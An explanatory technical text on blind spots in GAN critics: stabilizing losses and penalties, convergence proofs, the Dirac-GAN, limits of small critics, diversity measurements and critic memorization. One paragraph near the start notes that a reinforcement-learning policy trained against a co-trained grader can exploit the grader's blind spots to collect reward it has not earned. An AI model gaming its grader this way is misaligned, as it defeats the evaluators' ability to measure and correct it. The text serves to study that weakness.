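# Blind spots in adversarial critics whose training has been stabilized

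## What a critic does in adversarial training, and how its training is stabilized

Adversarial training uses one neural network to train another. The generator learns to produce samples, which are images in most of the research, and the critic, or discriminator, scores them. The critic is trained to give higher scores to real examples and lower scores to the generator's samples, while the generator is trained to produce samples that get higher scores. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this method, and the pair of networks is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

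GAN training breaks down easily, and much of the research since 2014 has gone into stabilizing it. Stable training is little evidence of a good critic, however. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a very large GAN called BigGAN on ImageNet photographs. The critics from runs that had not collapsed classified over 98% of the training photographs correctly but only 50–55% of held-out real photographs, about the rate of a coin toss. The generators trained against these critics nevertheless made the best ImageNet samples of their time. These results leave open how far to trust such a critic's score, and in particular whether it has blind spots, meaning inputs that it scores wrongly and that the generator or some other search can reach.

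### The game and its losses

In the original version the critic $D$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an input $x$ is real. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The critic's updates increase the following quantity and the generator's updates decrease it:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

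Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best possible critic for any fixed generator. At each point $x$ the critic needs one number $y$ that maximizes $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$, where $a$ is the density of real data at $x$ and $b$ the density of generated data. The maximum lies at $y = a/(a+b)$, so

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

If the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, the two densities are equal and $D^*$ is ½ everywhere on the data. The proof determines the critic's value only where real or generated data occur. On any other input, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so every $y$ gives the same objective value and the critic's score is unconstrained.

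Nobody computes $D^*$ in practice. Training alternates a few gradient steps on the critic with one on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used one step on each, arguing that training the critic to completion each time would take too much computation and would cause overfitting on a finite dataset.

Many later systems, BigGAN among them, replaced the logarithms with a hinge loss. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, write it as

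$$V_D = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\min(0,\,-1+D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\min(0,\,-1-D(G(z)))], \qquad V_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

The critic maximizes $V_D$ and the generator minimizes $V_G$. The critic's score $D$ can be any real number. A real image affects the critic's update only while its score is below 1, and a generated image only while its score is above −1. The generator's loss has no such margin, so a higher score for a generated image always lowers it.

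Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, changed what the game measures. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the least cost of turning one into the other, where moving a piece of probability costs its mass times the distance it travels. A duality theorem expresses that distance as a maximum over functions, which a critic can approximate:

$$\min_G \max_{\|D\|_L\le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

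The condition $\|D\|_L\le 1$ restricts the critic to 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most one unit per unit of change in the input. Without it, the critic could increase the difference between its average scores for real and fake inputs without limit by scaling up its scores. *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov, 2017) points out that, as a side effect, the score only ranks inputs and can no longer be read as a classification, with 1 for real and 0 for fake.

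Some reinforcement learning uses the same arrangement, with a grader that trains alongside a policy. The policy takes the generator's place and produces actions or answers instead of images. Its updates raise the score it gets from the grader, while the grader's updates correct its scores on whatever the policy now produces. A blind spot in the grader therefore gives the policy reward it has not earned.

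### How the training fails

The generator's and critic's updates can cycle instead of converging. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) explain this cycle in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* and prove that it never settles in a game with one parameter per player. While the generator's output is far from the data, the critic's score slopes upward towards the data, and the slope steepens as the critic gets better at separating the two. The slope is steepest when the generator's output reaches the data, so the output overshoots. The critic then has to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens from the other side.

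Training can also fail because the critic is too good. Early in training, generated samples look nothing like the data, so the critic rejects them with near certainty. The term $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is then nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. This objective has the same fixed point and gives stronger gradients early on, but it doesn't remove the problem. Miyato and colleagues note that when real and generated data occupy regions that don't overlap, some critic separates them perfectly and has zero gradient with respect to its input, which stops the generator's training.

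The Wasserstein distance was meant to give the generator a useful gradient where the original objective gives none. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with two parallel line segments in the plane, a distance $\theta$ apart, one for the real data and one for the generator's output. With an optimal critic, the original objective amounts to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals $\log 2$ for every nonzero $\theta$ and so doesn't indicate which way to move the generator's segment. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other.

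In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this happens when the generator trains too long without an update to the critic. Arjovsky and colleagues explain that the best generator against a fixed critic produces only the points the critic scores highest. Mode collapse is therefore a case of the generator exploiting the critic, which the critic's continuing updates normally interrupt. Arjovsky and colleagues concluded that training the critic to optimality before each generator step makes collapse impossible. Real runs stop well short of optimality, though, and Brock and colleagues still saw some BigGAN models produce only one or two images for certain classes.

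### The stabilizers

A stabilizer is any change to the loss, the network or the update schedule meant to prevent these failures. Several stabilizers limit the critic's slope because $D^*$, written as the logarithm of a density ratio, can have a gradient that is unbounded or impossible to compute.

Weight clipping is the crudest method. After each critic update, Arjovsky and colleagues forced every weight $w$ back into a small interval:

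$$w \leftarrow \text{clip}(w,\,-c,\,c), \qquad c = 0.01$$

Clipping the critic's weights bounds its slope, but the exact bound is unknown because it depends on the architecture. The inventors called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the clipping limit $c$ is large, the weights take a long time to reach it and the critic trains slowly. If $c$ is small, gradients vanish in deep networks. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that clipping also pushes the critic towards overly simple functions.

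Gulrajani and colleagues proposed the one-centered gradient penalty in its place. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient norm never exceeds 1, so they added a term to the critic's loss that penalizes any departure of the norm from 1:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|_2-1)^2\big], \qquad \hat x = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)G(z), \quad \epsilon\sim U[0,1]$$

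The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 10, and the critic takes five steps for each generator step. The penalty applies at random points on straight lines between a real and a generated sample. To test the method, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random architectures and trained each on small ImageNet images, once with the standard GAN loss and once with theirs. They scored the results with the Inception Score, which rises when a pretrained classifier labels each image confidently and assigns varied labels across the whole set. At a score threshold of 5.0, both methods succeeded on 42 architectures and only the penalized version succeeded on 147. There were no architectures on which only the standard GAN succeeded. The researchers say they chose the set of architectures to show a regime where the method works.

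Petzka and colleagues observe that an optimal critic has slope 1 on lines between particular matched pairs of points, whereas training draws the pairs at random. They therefore prefer a one-sided term, $(\max\{0,\|\nabla D(\hat x)\|-1\})^2$, that penalizes only slopes above 1. Miyato and colleagues object that the penalty constrains the critic only near the generator's current output, which changes during training.

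The zero-centered penalty $R_1$, which Mescheder and colleagues introduced, targets the overshoot described above. It acts on real data only:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]$$

The $R_1$ penalty pulls the critic's slope towards zero on real data, so that the critic doesn't push the generator away once it matches the data. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) explains that a one-centered penalty still favours a non-zero slope there, and its GAN pairs $R_1$ with $R_2$, the same term on generated samples. $R_1$ can reduce sample quality. Brock and colleagues found that at the usual strength, $\gamma = 10$, BigGAN stopped collapsing but lost 45% of its Inception Score. At $\gamma = 1$, the weakest setting that still prevented sudden collapse, it lost 20%. They got better images by leaving the penalty out, letting the run collapse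 late, and keeping a copy of the model from before the collapse.

Spectral normalization works on the weights instead of on sampled inputs. Miyato and colleagues divide each weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value $\sigma(W)$, the most by which it can stretch any vector:

$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)}, \qquad \|D\|_L \le \prod_{l}\sigma(\bar W^{\,l}) = 1$$

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Common activation functions such as ReLU do not increase it, so with each layer normalized, the whole critic has a constant of at most 1. This bound holds for every input, including those far from any data. An iterative estimate of $\sigma(W)$ that takes little compute is enough. BigGAN applies the method to both the generator and the critic, and its training runs on ImageNet still collapsed.

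The two time-scale update rule leaves the loss alone and gives each network its own learning rate. In the notation of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, the critic's parameters $w$ and the generator's parameters $\theta$ follow

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + b(n)\,\tilde g_n, \qquad \theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + a(n)\,\tilde h_n, \qquad \frac{a(n)}{b(n)}\to 0$$

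where $\tilde g_n$ and $\tilde h_n$ are noisy gradient steps. The generator moves slowly enough for the critic to settle against it. The proof of convergence follows earlier work on actor-critic learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods in which a policy and an estimator of its value train together. Heusel and colleagues judged their experiments with a measure they introduced for the purpose, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It fits one Gaussian to a pretrained classifier's features of real images, another to its features of generated ones, and takes the distance between them, so lower is better. On a dataset of celebrity faces the best FID fell from 21.4 with a shared learning rate to 12.5 with separate ones. The generator's rate in that experiment was actually fifty times the critic's, the reverse of what the formula suggests. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning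 rate doesn't translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other, which is fair, but it means that the theory gives little help in choosing the numbers.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters next to the parameters in training:

$$\bar\theta_n = \beta\,\bar\theta_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_n$$

In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) show that in simple bilinear games the averaged parameters still circle the equilibrium, but in cycles that shrink towards zero as $\beta$ approaches 1. BigGAN uses $\beta = 0.9999$ and draws its final images from the averaged generator. This averaging improves the samples without changing the critic.

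These formulas act on slopes, step sizes and averages. None of them contains a held-out real image, or a bad image that the critic scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly notes that Lipschitz control in Wasserstein GANs does not remove mode collapse or guarantee that the network has found the optimal critic.

### Stability, generalization and resistance to search

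A training run is stable if its losses and outputs do not oscillate, diverge or collapse. To measure stability, one records both networks' losses and the FID at intervals, over several random initializations, and looks for cycles and sudden drops. One can also track the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which Brock and colleagues found the most informative of the statistics they monitored. Collapse is easy to notice; in BigGAN, for example, sample quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations.

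Generalization is about how a critic scores data it was not trained on. It is measured by the generalization gap, the difference between the critic's average score on real training data and its average score on real data held out of training. For a Wasserstein critic, the gap must be measured in scores rather than accuracy, because no particular score separates real from fake. A small gap is not enough to make a critic good, since a critic that gives every input the same score has no gap and its output never oscillates.

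Resistance to search concerns the worst input someone can find, whereas the generalization gap is an average. The natural way to measure it is to freeze the critic and run an optimizer against it, using either gradient ascent on a single input or a new generator trained from scratch. The score the optimizer reaches is then compared with an independent judgment of quality, from human raters or a measure such as FID, because the optimizer is maximizing the critic's own score. The result depends on how thorough the search is, so a weak search that finds nothing is poor evidence that the critic has no blind spots.

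A critic that generalizes well to held-out photographs can still have blind spots, because those photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. A search can reach inputs that neither the camera nor the generator ever produced, where the original objective doesn't constrain the score. Ordinary training partly hides the problem, because whenever the generator drifts into a blind spot, its samples there become training examples for the critic.

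The best reason to expect a stabilized critic to resist search as well is its limited slope, which limits how much a small change to an input can change the score. For a fixed change to each pixel value, that limit grows with the number of dimensions. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values. If they run from −1 to 1, shifting each by 0.01, or half a percent of the range, moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 2.2, so a critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may change its score by as much as 2.2. The hinge loss requires a gap of only 2 between the scores of real and generated images. Only an attack on trained critics can show whether their scores change by nearly that much.

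## What proofs of convergence say about the critic

Several stabilizers come with a proof that training converges, meaning that both networks' parameters settle at an equilibrium where neither network can improve its own loss while the other stays fixed. Convergence is a stronger property than looking stable, but the proofs constrain the critic's scores only on or near the real and generated data. A GAN with one parameter per network shows how little this guarantees about the critic.

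### A game with two parameters

Mescheder and colleagues proved that training can cycle forever in a game called the Dirac-GAN. The real data are a single point, $x=0$. The generator always outputs a single point, $\theta$, and the critic is the line $D(x)=\psi x$. Training adjusts only $\theta$ and $\psi$.

In this example the critic gives high scores to fakes, the reverse of the usual convention, so the generator tries to lower its score. The objective is

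$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The critic increases $L$ and the generator decreases it. The term $f(0)$ comes from the real data, which score 0 whatever the slope $\psi$ is. With very small steps, training follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

Both rates are zero only at $\theta=\psi=0$, so that is the only equilibrium. Since $f'(t) = 1/(1+e^t)$, we have $f'(0)=\tfrac12$, and close to the equilibrium the motion is approximately linear:

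$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are $\pm 0.5i$. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, and the two players circle the equilibrium. This happens at any distance, because $\theta\frac{d\theta}{dt}+\psi\frac{d\psi}{dt}=0$ and therefore $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes. If the players instead take finite steps simultaneously with learning rate $h$, each step multiplies $\theta^2+\psi^2$ by $1+h^2f'(\psi\theta)^2$, so they spiral outwards at every learning rate.

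A zero-centered gradient penalty removes the cycle. The critic's slope is $\psi$ everywhere, so the penalties $R_1$ and $R_2$ both equal $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, which adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the critic's rate of change. The lower right entry of the matrix becomes $-\gamma$, the eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda(\lambda+\gamma)+\tfrac14=0$, and so

$$\lambda = \frac{-\gamma\pm\sqrt{\gamma^2-1}}{2}$$

| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | What the players do |
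|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm 0.5i$ | circle forever |
| 0.2 | $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$ | spiral in, losing about 72% of their distance per lap |
| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | approach without rotating |
| 10 | $-0.025$ and $-9.97$ | approach without rotating, but very slowly |

The learning rate still matters. For $\gamma\le 1$, simultaneous steps converge near the equilibrium only if $h<4\gamma$, so a weak penalty needs small steps.

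Some of the other stabilizers fail on this example. For a Wasserstein critic with slopes limited to 1, the best $\psi$ is 1 when $\theta$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the critic has to jump each time the generator crosses the data. Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with a fixed number of critic steps per generator step does not converge, with or without the one-centered penalty. Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to real and generated points does work, and gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty of strength $\gamma=\sigma^2/2$.

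### What the converged critic is worth

At the equilibrium $\psi=0$, so $D(x)=0$ for every $x$. The critic gives the real data point the same score as a point a thousand units away, so nobody can exploit it, but it is also useless for judging quality.

A real run stops after a finite number of steps, when $\psi$ is close to zero but almost never equal to it. Suppose the critic's updates stop at $\psi=0.5$ and the generator keeps training. The generator now minimizes $f(0.5\,\theta)$, which is −0.69 at the data, −5.0 at $\theta=-10$ and −50 at $\theta=-100$. This function has no minimum, so the generator can lower its loss without limit by moving away from the data. Its gradient grows from $\psi/2$ at the data to nearly $\psi$ far from it. With the alternative generator objective that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the loss has a lower bound, but the generator still drifts away forever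 at a decreasing speed.

A smaller slope only slows the generator down. With $\psi=0.01$ it has to travel fifty times as far for the same score, and nothing stops it. The penalty makes training converge, but the generator can exploit a critic frozen at almost any moment of that training. Continued updates to the critic keep the generator near the data by reversing the slope whenever the generator has gone too far.

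The example exaggerates the problem in one respect. A straight line cannot score points on both sides of the data as fake, but a neural network can, and a generator trained against a frozen network of that shape might stay where it is. Experiments have to show whether real critics have this shape. Mescheder and colleagues found that neural-network critics trained with $R_1$ or $R_2$ on two-dimensional data ended up with a score of 0 throughout a neighbourhood of the data.

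### What the general theorems assume

Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that unpenalized training converges locally when the real and generated distributions are both spread smoothly over the whole space. Images probably lie instead on a much thinner surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and the unpenalized loss does not make the critic flat in directions that lead off that surface. As a result, the critic pushes the generator away from the data even after the generator has reproduced it exactly.

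Mescheder and colleagues proved that either $R_1$ or $R_2$ repairs this for general networks. If training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough, the parameters converge to an equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Some setting of the generator's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the equilibrium critic is 0 on the data and in a small neighbourhood around it.
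- The loss function satisfies $f'(0)\neq0$ and $f''(0)<0$, as the logistic loss does.
- The equilibria form smooth surfaces in parameter space, and the critic is expressive enough to detect any small departure of the generator from the data distribution.

The theorem does not cover the effects of a finite training set or generators that cannot match the data. The researchers list both as future work.

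The proof also defines exactly which critics count as converged. They are the ones for which

$$h(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[|D_\psi(x)|^2 + \|\nabla_x D_\psi(x)\|^2\big] = 0$$

This expectation is over real data only. Suppose the data is at $x=0$ and the critic outputs 0 for $|x|\le1$ and $-5(|x|-1)$ beyond that. The critic is zero and flat around the data, so $h=0$, and a generator at 0 gets no gradient. But in the convention of the Dirac-GAN, where low scores mean real, this critic scores every point with $|x|>1$ as more real than the data. If the critic stopped updating, a generator starting at $\theta=2$ would move away from the data, as it does with the straight-line critic.

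Kim, Park and Hwang (2018), in *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty μ-Wasserstein GAN*, proved local stability for the Wasserstein loss with a zero-centered gradient penalty applied at points from almost any distribution. In the simpler version of their conditions, the penalty points must cover the data at equilibrium and, as the generator approaches it, lie within a small neighbourhood of the data. Training converged about as well when they deliberately chose odd penalty points that met the conditions. Local stability therefore doesn't require penalizing the critic's slope far from the data.

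The theorem that Heusel and colleagues use for the two time-scale rule doesn't require training to start near an equilibrium where the generator matches the data, but its other conditions are strict. The gradients must be Lipschitz, which rules out networks with ReLU activations, the learning rates must shrink over time, and the parameters must stay bounded. For every fixed generator, the critic's training must also have a stable end point that varies smoothly with the generator. Under these conditions, training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, in which neither network can reduce its loss by a small change to its own parameters. The theorem doesn't require the generator to match the data at that equilibrium, and the critic's loss depends only on real and generated samples.

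The unpenalized Dirac-GAN already violates the condition on the critic's end point. For any $\theta$ other than 0, a steeper slope always improves the critic, so it has no end point. Mescheder and colleagues tested the two time-scale rule on this example and found that it did not help.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues extended the local result to another loss in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. Their loss compares each generated sample with a real one:

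$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\big]$$

In the Dirac-GAN, the critic's score at the real point is 0, so the loss is $f(\psi\theta)$ and the eigenvalues are the same as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training with this loss can fail to converge without a penalty but converges locally with $R_1$ or $R_2$, under assumptions like those of Mescheder and colleagues.

They then trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, and used a pretrained classifier to count how many kinds the generator produced. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged early under both the ordinary loss and the new one. For the new loss, no value of $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 100 helped. The theorem covers $R_1$ alone, but only when training starts near the equilibrium, which Huang and colleagues call highly unlikely early in training. In every failed run,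 the critic's gradient exploded on generated samples, where $R_1$ does not penalize it.

With $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, both losses trained stably, but the generator with the ordinary loss produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image, while the generator with the new loss produced all of them. Huang and colleagues explain that the ordinary loss trains the critic only to separate real from generated samples, so the generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary. The new loss compares each sample with a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real sample. Counting kinds is a coarse measure, though, because a generator that had learned a single image of each kind would also reach 1,000.

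### An equilibrium without the distribution

The convergence proof of Mescheder and colleagues assumes a critic that detects any small departure from the data distribution. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a critic with a limited number of parameters can miss very large departures.

They measure the gap between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ by how much better the best critic $D$ in a given class $\mathcal F$ does at telling them apart than a critic that always outputs ½. If $V(D)$ is the critic's payoff, the gap is

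$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal F} V(D) - 2\phi(\tfrac12), \qquad V(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,\phi(D(x)) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\,\phi(1-D(y))$$

The function $\phi$ depends on the loss, and is essentially a logarithm for the original GAN and the identity for the Wasserstein version. When $\mathcal F$ contains only networks with $p$ parameters, the distance is called the neural net distance.

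Their central theorem compares $\mu$ with a finite sample of it. For a single fixed critic, the chance that its average over $m$ samples misses the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially in $m\varepsilon^2$. Critics with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so a finite grid of critics, with a size exponential in $p$, can stand in for the whole class. It follows that every critic in the class is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ at once, with high probability, when

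$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\Delta$ bounds the values of $\phi$, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the critic with respect to its parameters, and $L_\phi$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$.

The distance measured on the training samples is close to the distance between the full distributions, so the measurement generalizes. But a generator that only reproduces $m$ stored images, picking one at random each time, also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution as measured by any critic with $p$ parameters. More real images don't help, because the limit comes from the critic's size.

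An unlimited critic could distinguish a distribution from any finite sample of it. Arora and colleagues show that for Gaussian data in many dimensions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is $\log 2$, its largest possible value. The Wasserstein distance between them is at least 1.1, even if the sample size grows as any polynomial in the dimension. The usual interpretation of a GAN's objective as one of these distances therefore fails for the limited critics that people train.

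The theorem also yields an approximate equilibrium when the generator can place all its output arbitrarily close to any chosen point. This equilibrium pairs a uniform mixture of roughly $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ generators with a critic that outputs ½ for every input, and neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy. Arora and colleagues also combine the mixture into a single network with one more layer and on the order of $p^2$ parameters, ignoring the logarithm and the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$. The critic in this equilibrium is as uninformative as the converged critic of the Dirac-GAN, and the generator need not have learned the distribution.

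How much this matters in practice depends on two things the proof doesn't settle. One is whether training finds such an equilibrium. Arora and colleagues point out that backpropagation may not find it even though it exists. The other is the size of the bound. For a critic with a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million images, before the constant and the logarithm. That is hundreds of times the size of a typical face dataset, so a generator could exploit the weakness and still produce more variety than its training set contains. Arora and colleagues add that samples may look realistic to people anyway, if human vision is a network of moderate capacity.

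### Counting images with the birthday paradox

To find out whether trained generators do have this low diversity, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many distinct images they produce. Their test relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator produces $N$ images with equal probability, a sample of $s$ images contains a duplicate with probability of about

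$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

This passes one half at $s\approx1.18\sqrt N$, so the sample size at which duplicates become common reveals $N$.

Arora and Zhang draw $s$ images, have a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs, check those pairs by eye for duplicates, and repeat. If at least half the samples contain a duplicate, they take $s^2$ as the estimate of $N$. For faces, they measure similarity by the distance between pixel values. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they use the features of a trained classifier. A better similarity measure could only turn up more duplicates, so they treat their estimates as upper bounds.

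| Generator | Training data | Sample size $s$ | Estimate $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN | CelebA faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, a mixture of three DCGANs | CelebA faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, which also learns to map images back to noise | CelebA faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, automobiles or frogs | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 250,000 |

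CelebA contains just over 200,000 photographs, so DCGAN produced fewer distinct faces than it had trained on. The nearest training photographs looked clearly different from the duplicates, so the duplicates were not copies of training images. The estimate of 160,000 distinct faces is rough. The exact formula for a uniform distribution gives about 115,000, and Arora and Zhang's other measurement, a 90% chance of a duplicate among 640 images, implies about 89,000. All three are far below the variety of human faces.

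Based on the equilibrium theorem, Arora, Ge and colleagues proposed training a mixture of a few generators and critics. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five raised DCGAN's Inception Score from 7.16 to 7.72. On faces, a mixture of three did not improve the birthday estimate of sample variety. The two results come from different datasets, but together they suggest that a better-behaved game can make samples look better without making them more varied.

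Arora and Zhang also varied the critic's size and kept everything else fixed. The estimated number of images grew almost in proportion to the critic's size and then levelled off, roughly as expected from the theorem. They call this a crude first test, and it covers one simple architecture.

$s^2$ can severely underestimate how many images a generator produces if the generator produces some of them much more often than others. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that outputs one image 10% of the time and is uniform over a huge number of others. Twenty samples would probably contain a duplicate even though the generator is otherwise very diverse. They reply that such unevenness is itself a failure of training, which is a fair criticism of the generator. A DCGAN they trained on photographs of bedrooms had this fault, and 43 of 900 samples, about 5%, were corrupted images with the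 same noise pattern. The critic had therefore not stopped the generator from repeatedly producing an obviously bad image.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out the same assumption of uniform sampling and adds that a generator's output is continuous, so exact duplicates never occur. The number of duplicates therefore depends on which pairs a person judges to be the same picture. The method breaks down when images are blurry, and Arora and Zhang could not get a usable result from variational autoencoders, which train without a critic.

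Arora and colleagues published another study using the test in 2018. According to *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019), it found several times more modes than training examples on several datasets and concluded that GANs generalize to some extent even if they don't learn the distribution. The 2017 figure for DCGAN supports a harsher conclusion, but the ALI figure is consistent with this one.

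Thanh-Tung and colleagues accept the argument about small critics but say it leaves out large ones. A critic with enough parameters can separate any two finite samples, so it can tell $m$ stored images from the real data. They argue that its weakness is overfitting to the images it trains on. They also compare gradient penalties on convergence and generalization separately. They credit the penalty of Mescheder and colleagues with guaranteeing convergence, but not with improving how the critic scores unseen images.

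## Memorizing the training data

A critic memorizes when it learns to recognize the particular real images in its training set instead of what real images have in common. It then scores those images high and other real images much like fakes. BigGAN's critics did this, so their accuracy was over 98% on training photographs but at chance on held-out ones. A critic can memorize even in a run that never oscillates or collapses, because the training objective rewards memorization and most stabilizers don't change that.

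### Why a perfect separator exists

The optimal critic $D^*$ compares two densities, but a critic in training sees only two finite sets of images, $n$ real ones $x_i$ and $m$ generated ones $y_j$. Thanh-Tung and colleagues prove that the two sets have no image in common, with probability 1, even when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. A continuous random variable takes any particular value with probability zero, so

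$$P(\text{some } y_j \text{ equals some } x_i)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(y_j=x_i)=0$$

The finite sets of real and generated training images are disjoint, so some function scores every real image 1 and every generated image 0, and no critic can do better on the training objective. This function scores the training images the same way whether the generator is perfect or terrible, so its scores on them don't measure the generator's quality. Against a perfect generator, $D^*$, the optimal critic for the underlying distributions, would be ½ everywhere. More data doesn't solve the problem, because larger finite sets are still disjoint.

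Thanh-Tung and colleagues also describe this as a problem of wrong labels. The loss labels every generated image as fake, however good it is. As the generator improves, the critic's training set fills up with good images labeled as fake, and the critic can match those labels only by memorizing the images individually.

A simple network is enough to do this. Thanh-Tung and colleagues call a critic ε-optimal if it scores at least $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$ on every real training image and at most $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$ on every generated one. To build one, they scale all the images to length 1 and give the network one hidden unit per image $v_i$, whose weights are a copy of that image multiplied by a large constant $k$:

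$$D(v)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{e^{k\,v_i\cdot v}}{\sum_j e^{k\,v_j\cdot v}},\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\tfrac12+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\alpha & \text{if } v_i \text{ is real}\\[2pt] \tfrac12-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}-\alpha & \text{if } v_i \text{ is generated}\end{cases}$$

A training image matches its own stored copy better than it matches the other stored copies, so the network acts as a lookup table and outputs almost exactly that copy's weight. The small positive number $\alpha$ makes up for the other units' slight influence.

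The lookup table gives an image it has not stored the label of the nearest stored image. If the generator matches the data and the stored sets of real and generated images are the same size, that nearest image is as likely to be generated as real. The table then labels half of all held-out real images as real, which is close to the result for BigGAN's critics.

The table needs about $d(m+n)$ parameters for $m$ real and $n$ generated images with $d$ values each. For 50,000 real and 50,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, that is about 307 million. Storing just the real ImageNet photographs at 128 × 128 pixels would take about 63 billion. BigGAN's critic memorized its training photographs with 88 million parameters, or roughly 70 per photograph. Thanh-Tung and colleagues had expected deep networks to need far fewer parameters than the table.

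Memorization can also destabilize training. Suppose a critic stays ε-optimal while a generated image $y$ moves towards a real training image $x$. The scores must differ by at least $\epsilon$ however close the images get, so somewhere on the line between them the critic's slope is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\|x-y\|}$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$ and a distance of 0.01, the slope reaches 50. The generator learns from the average gradient over a batch of its samples, and Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that one sample with a huge gradient can dominate that average. The update then moves many samples towards the same training image, causing mode collapse.

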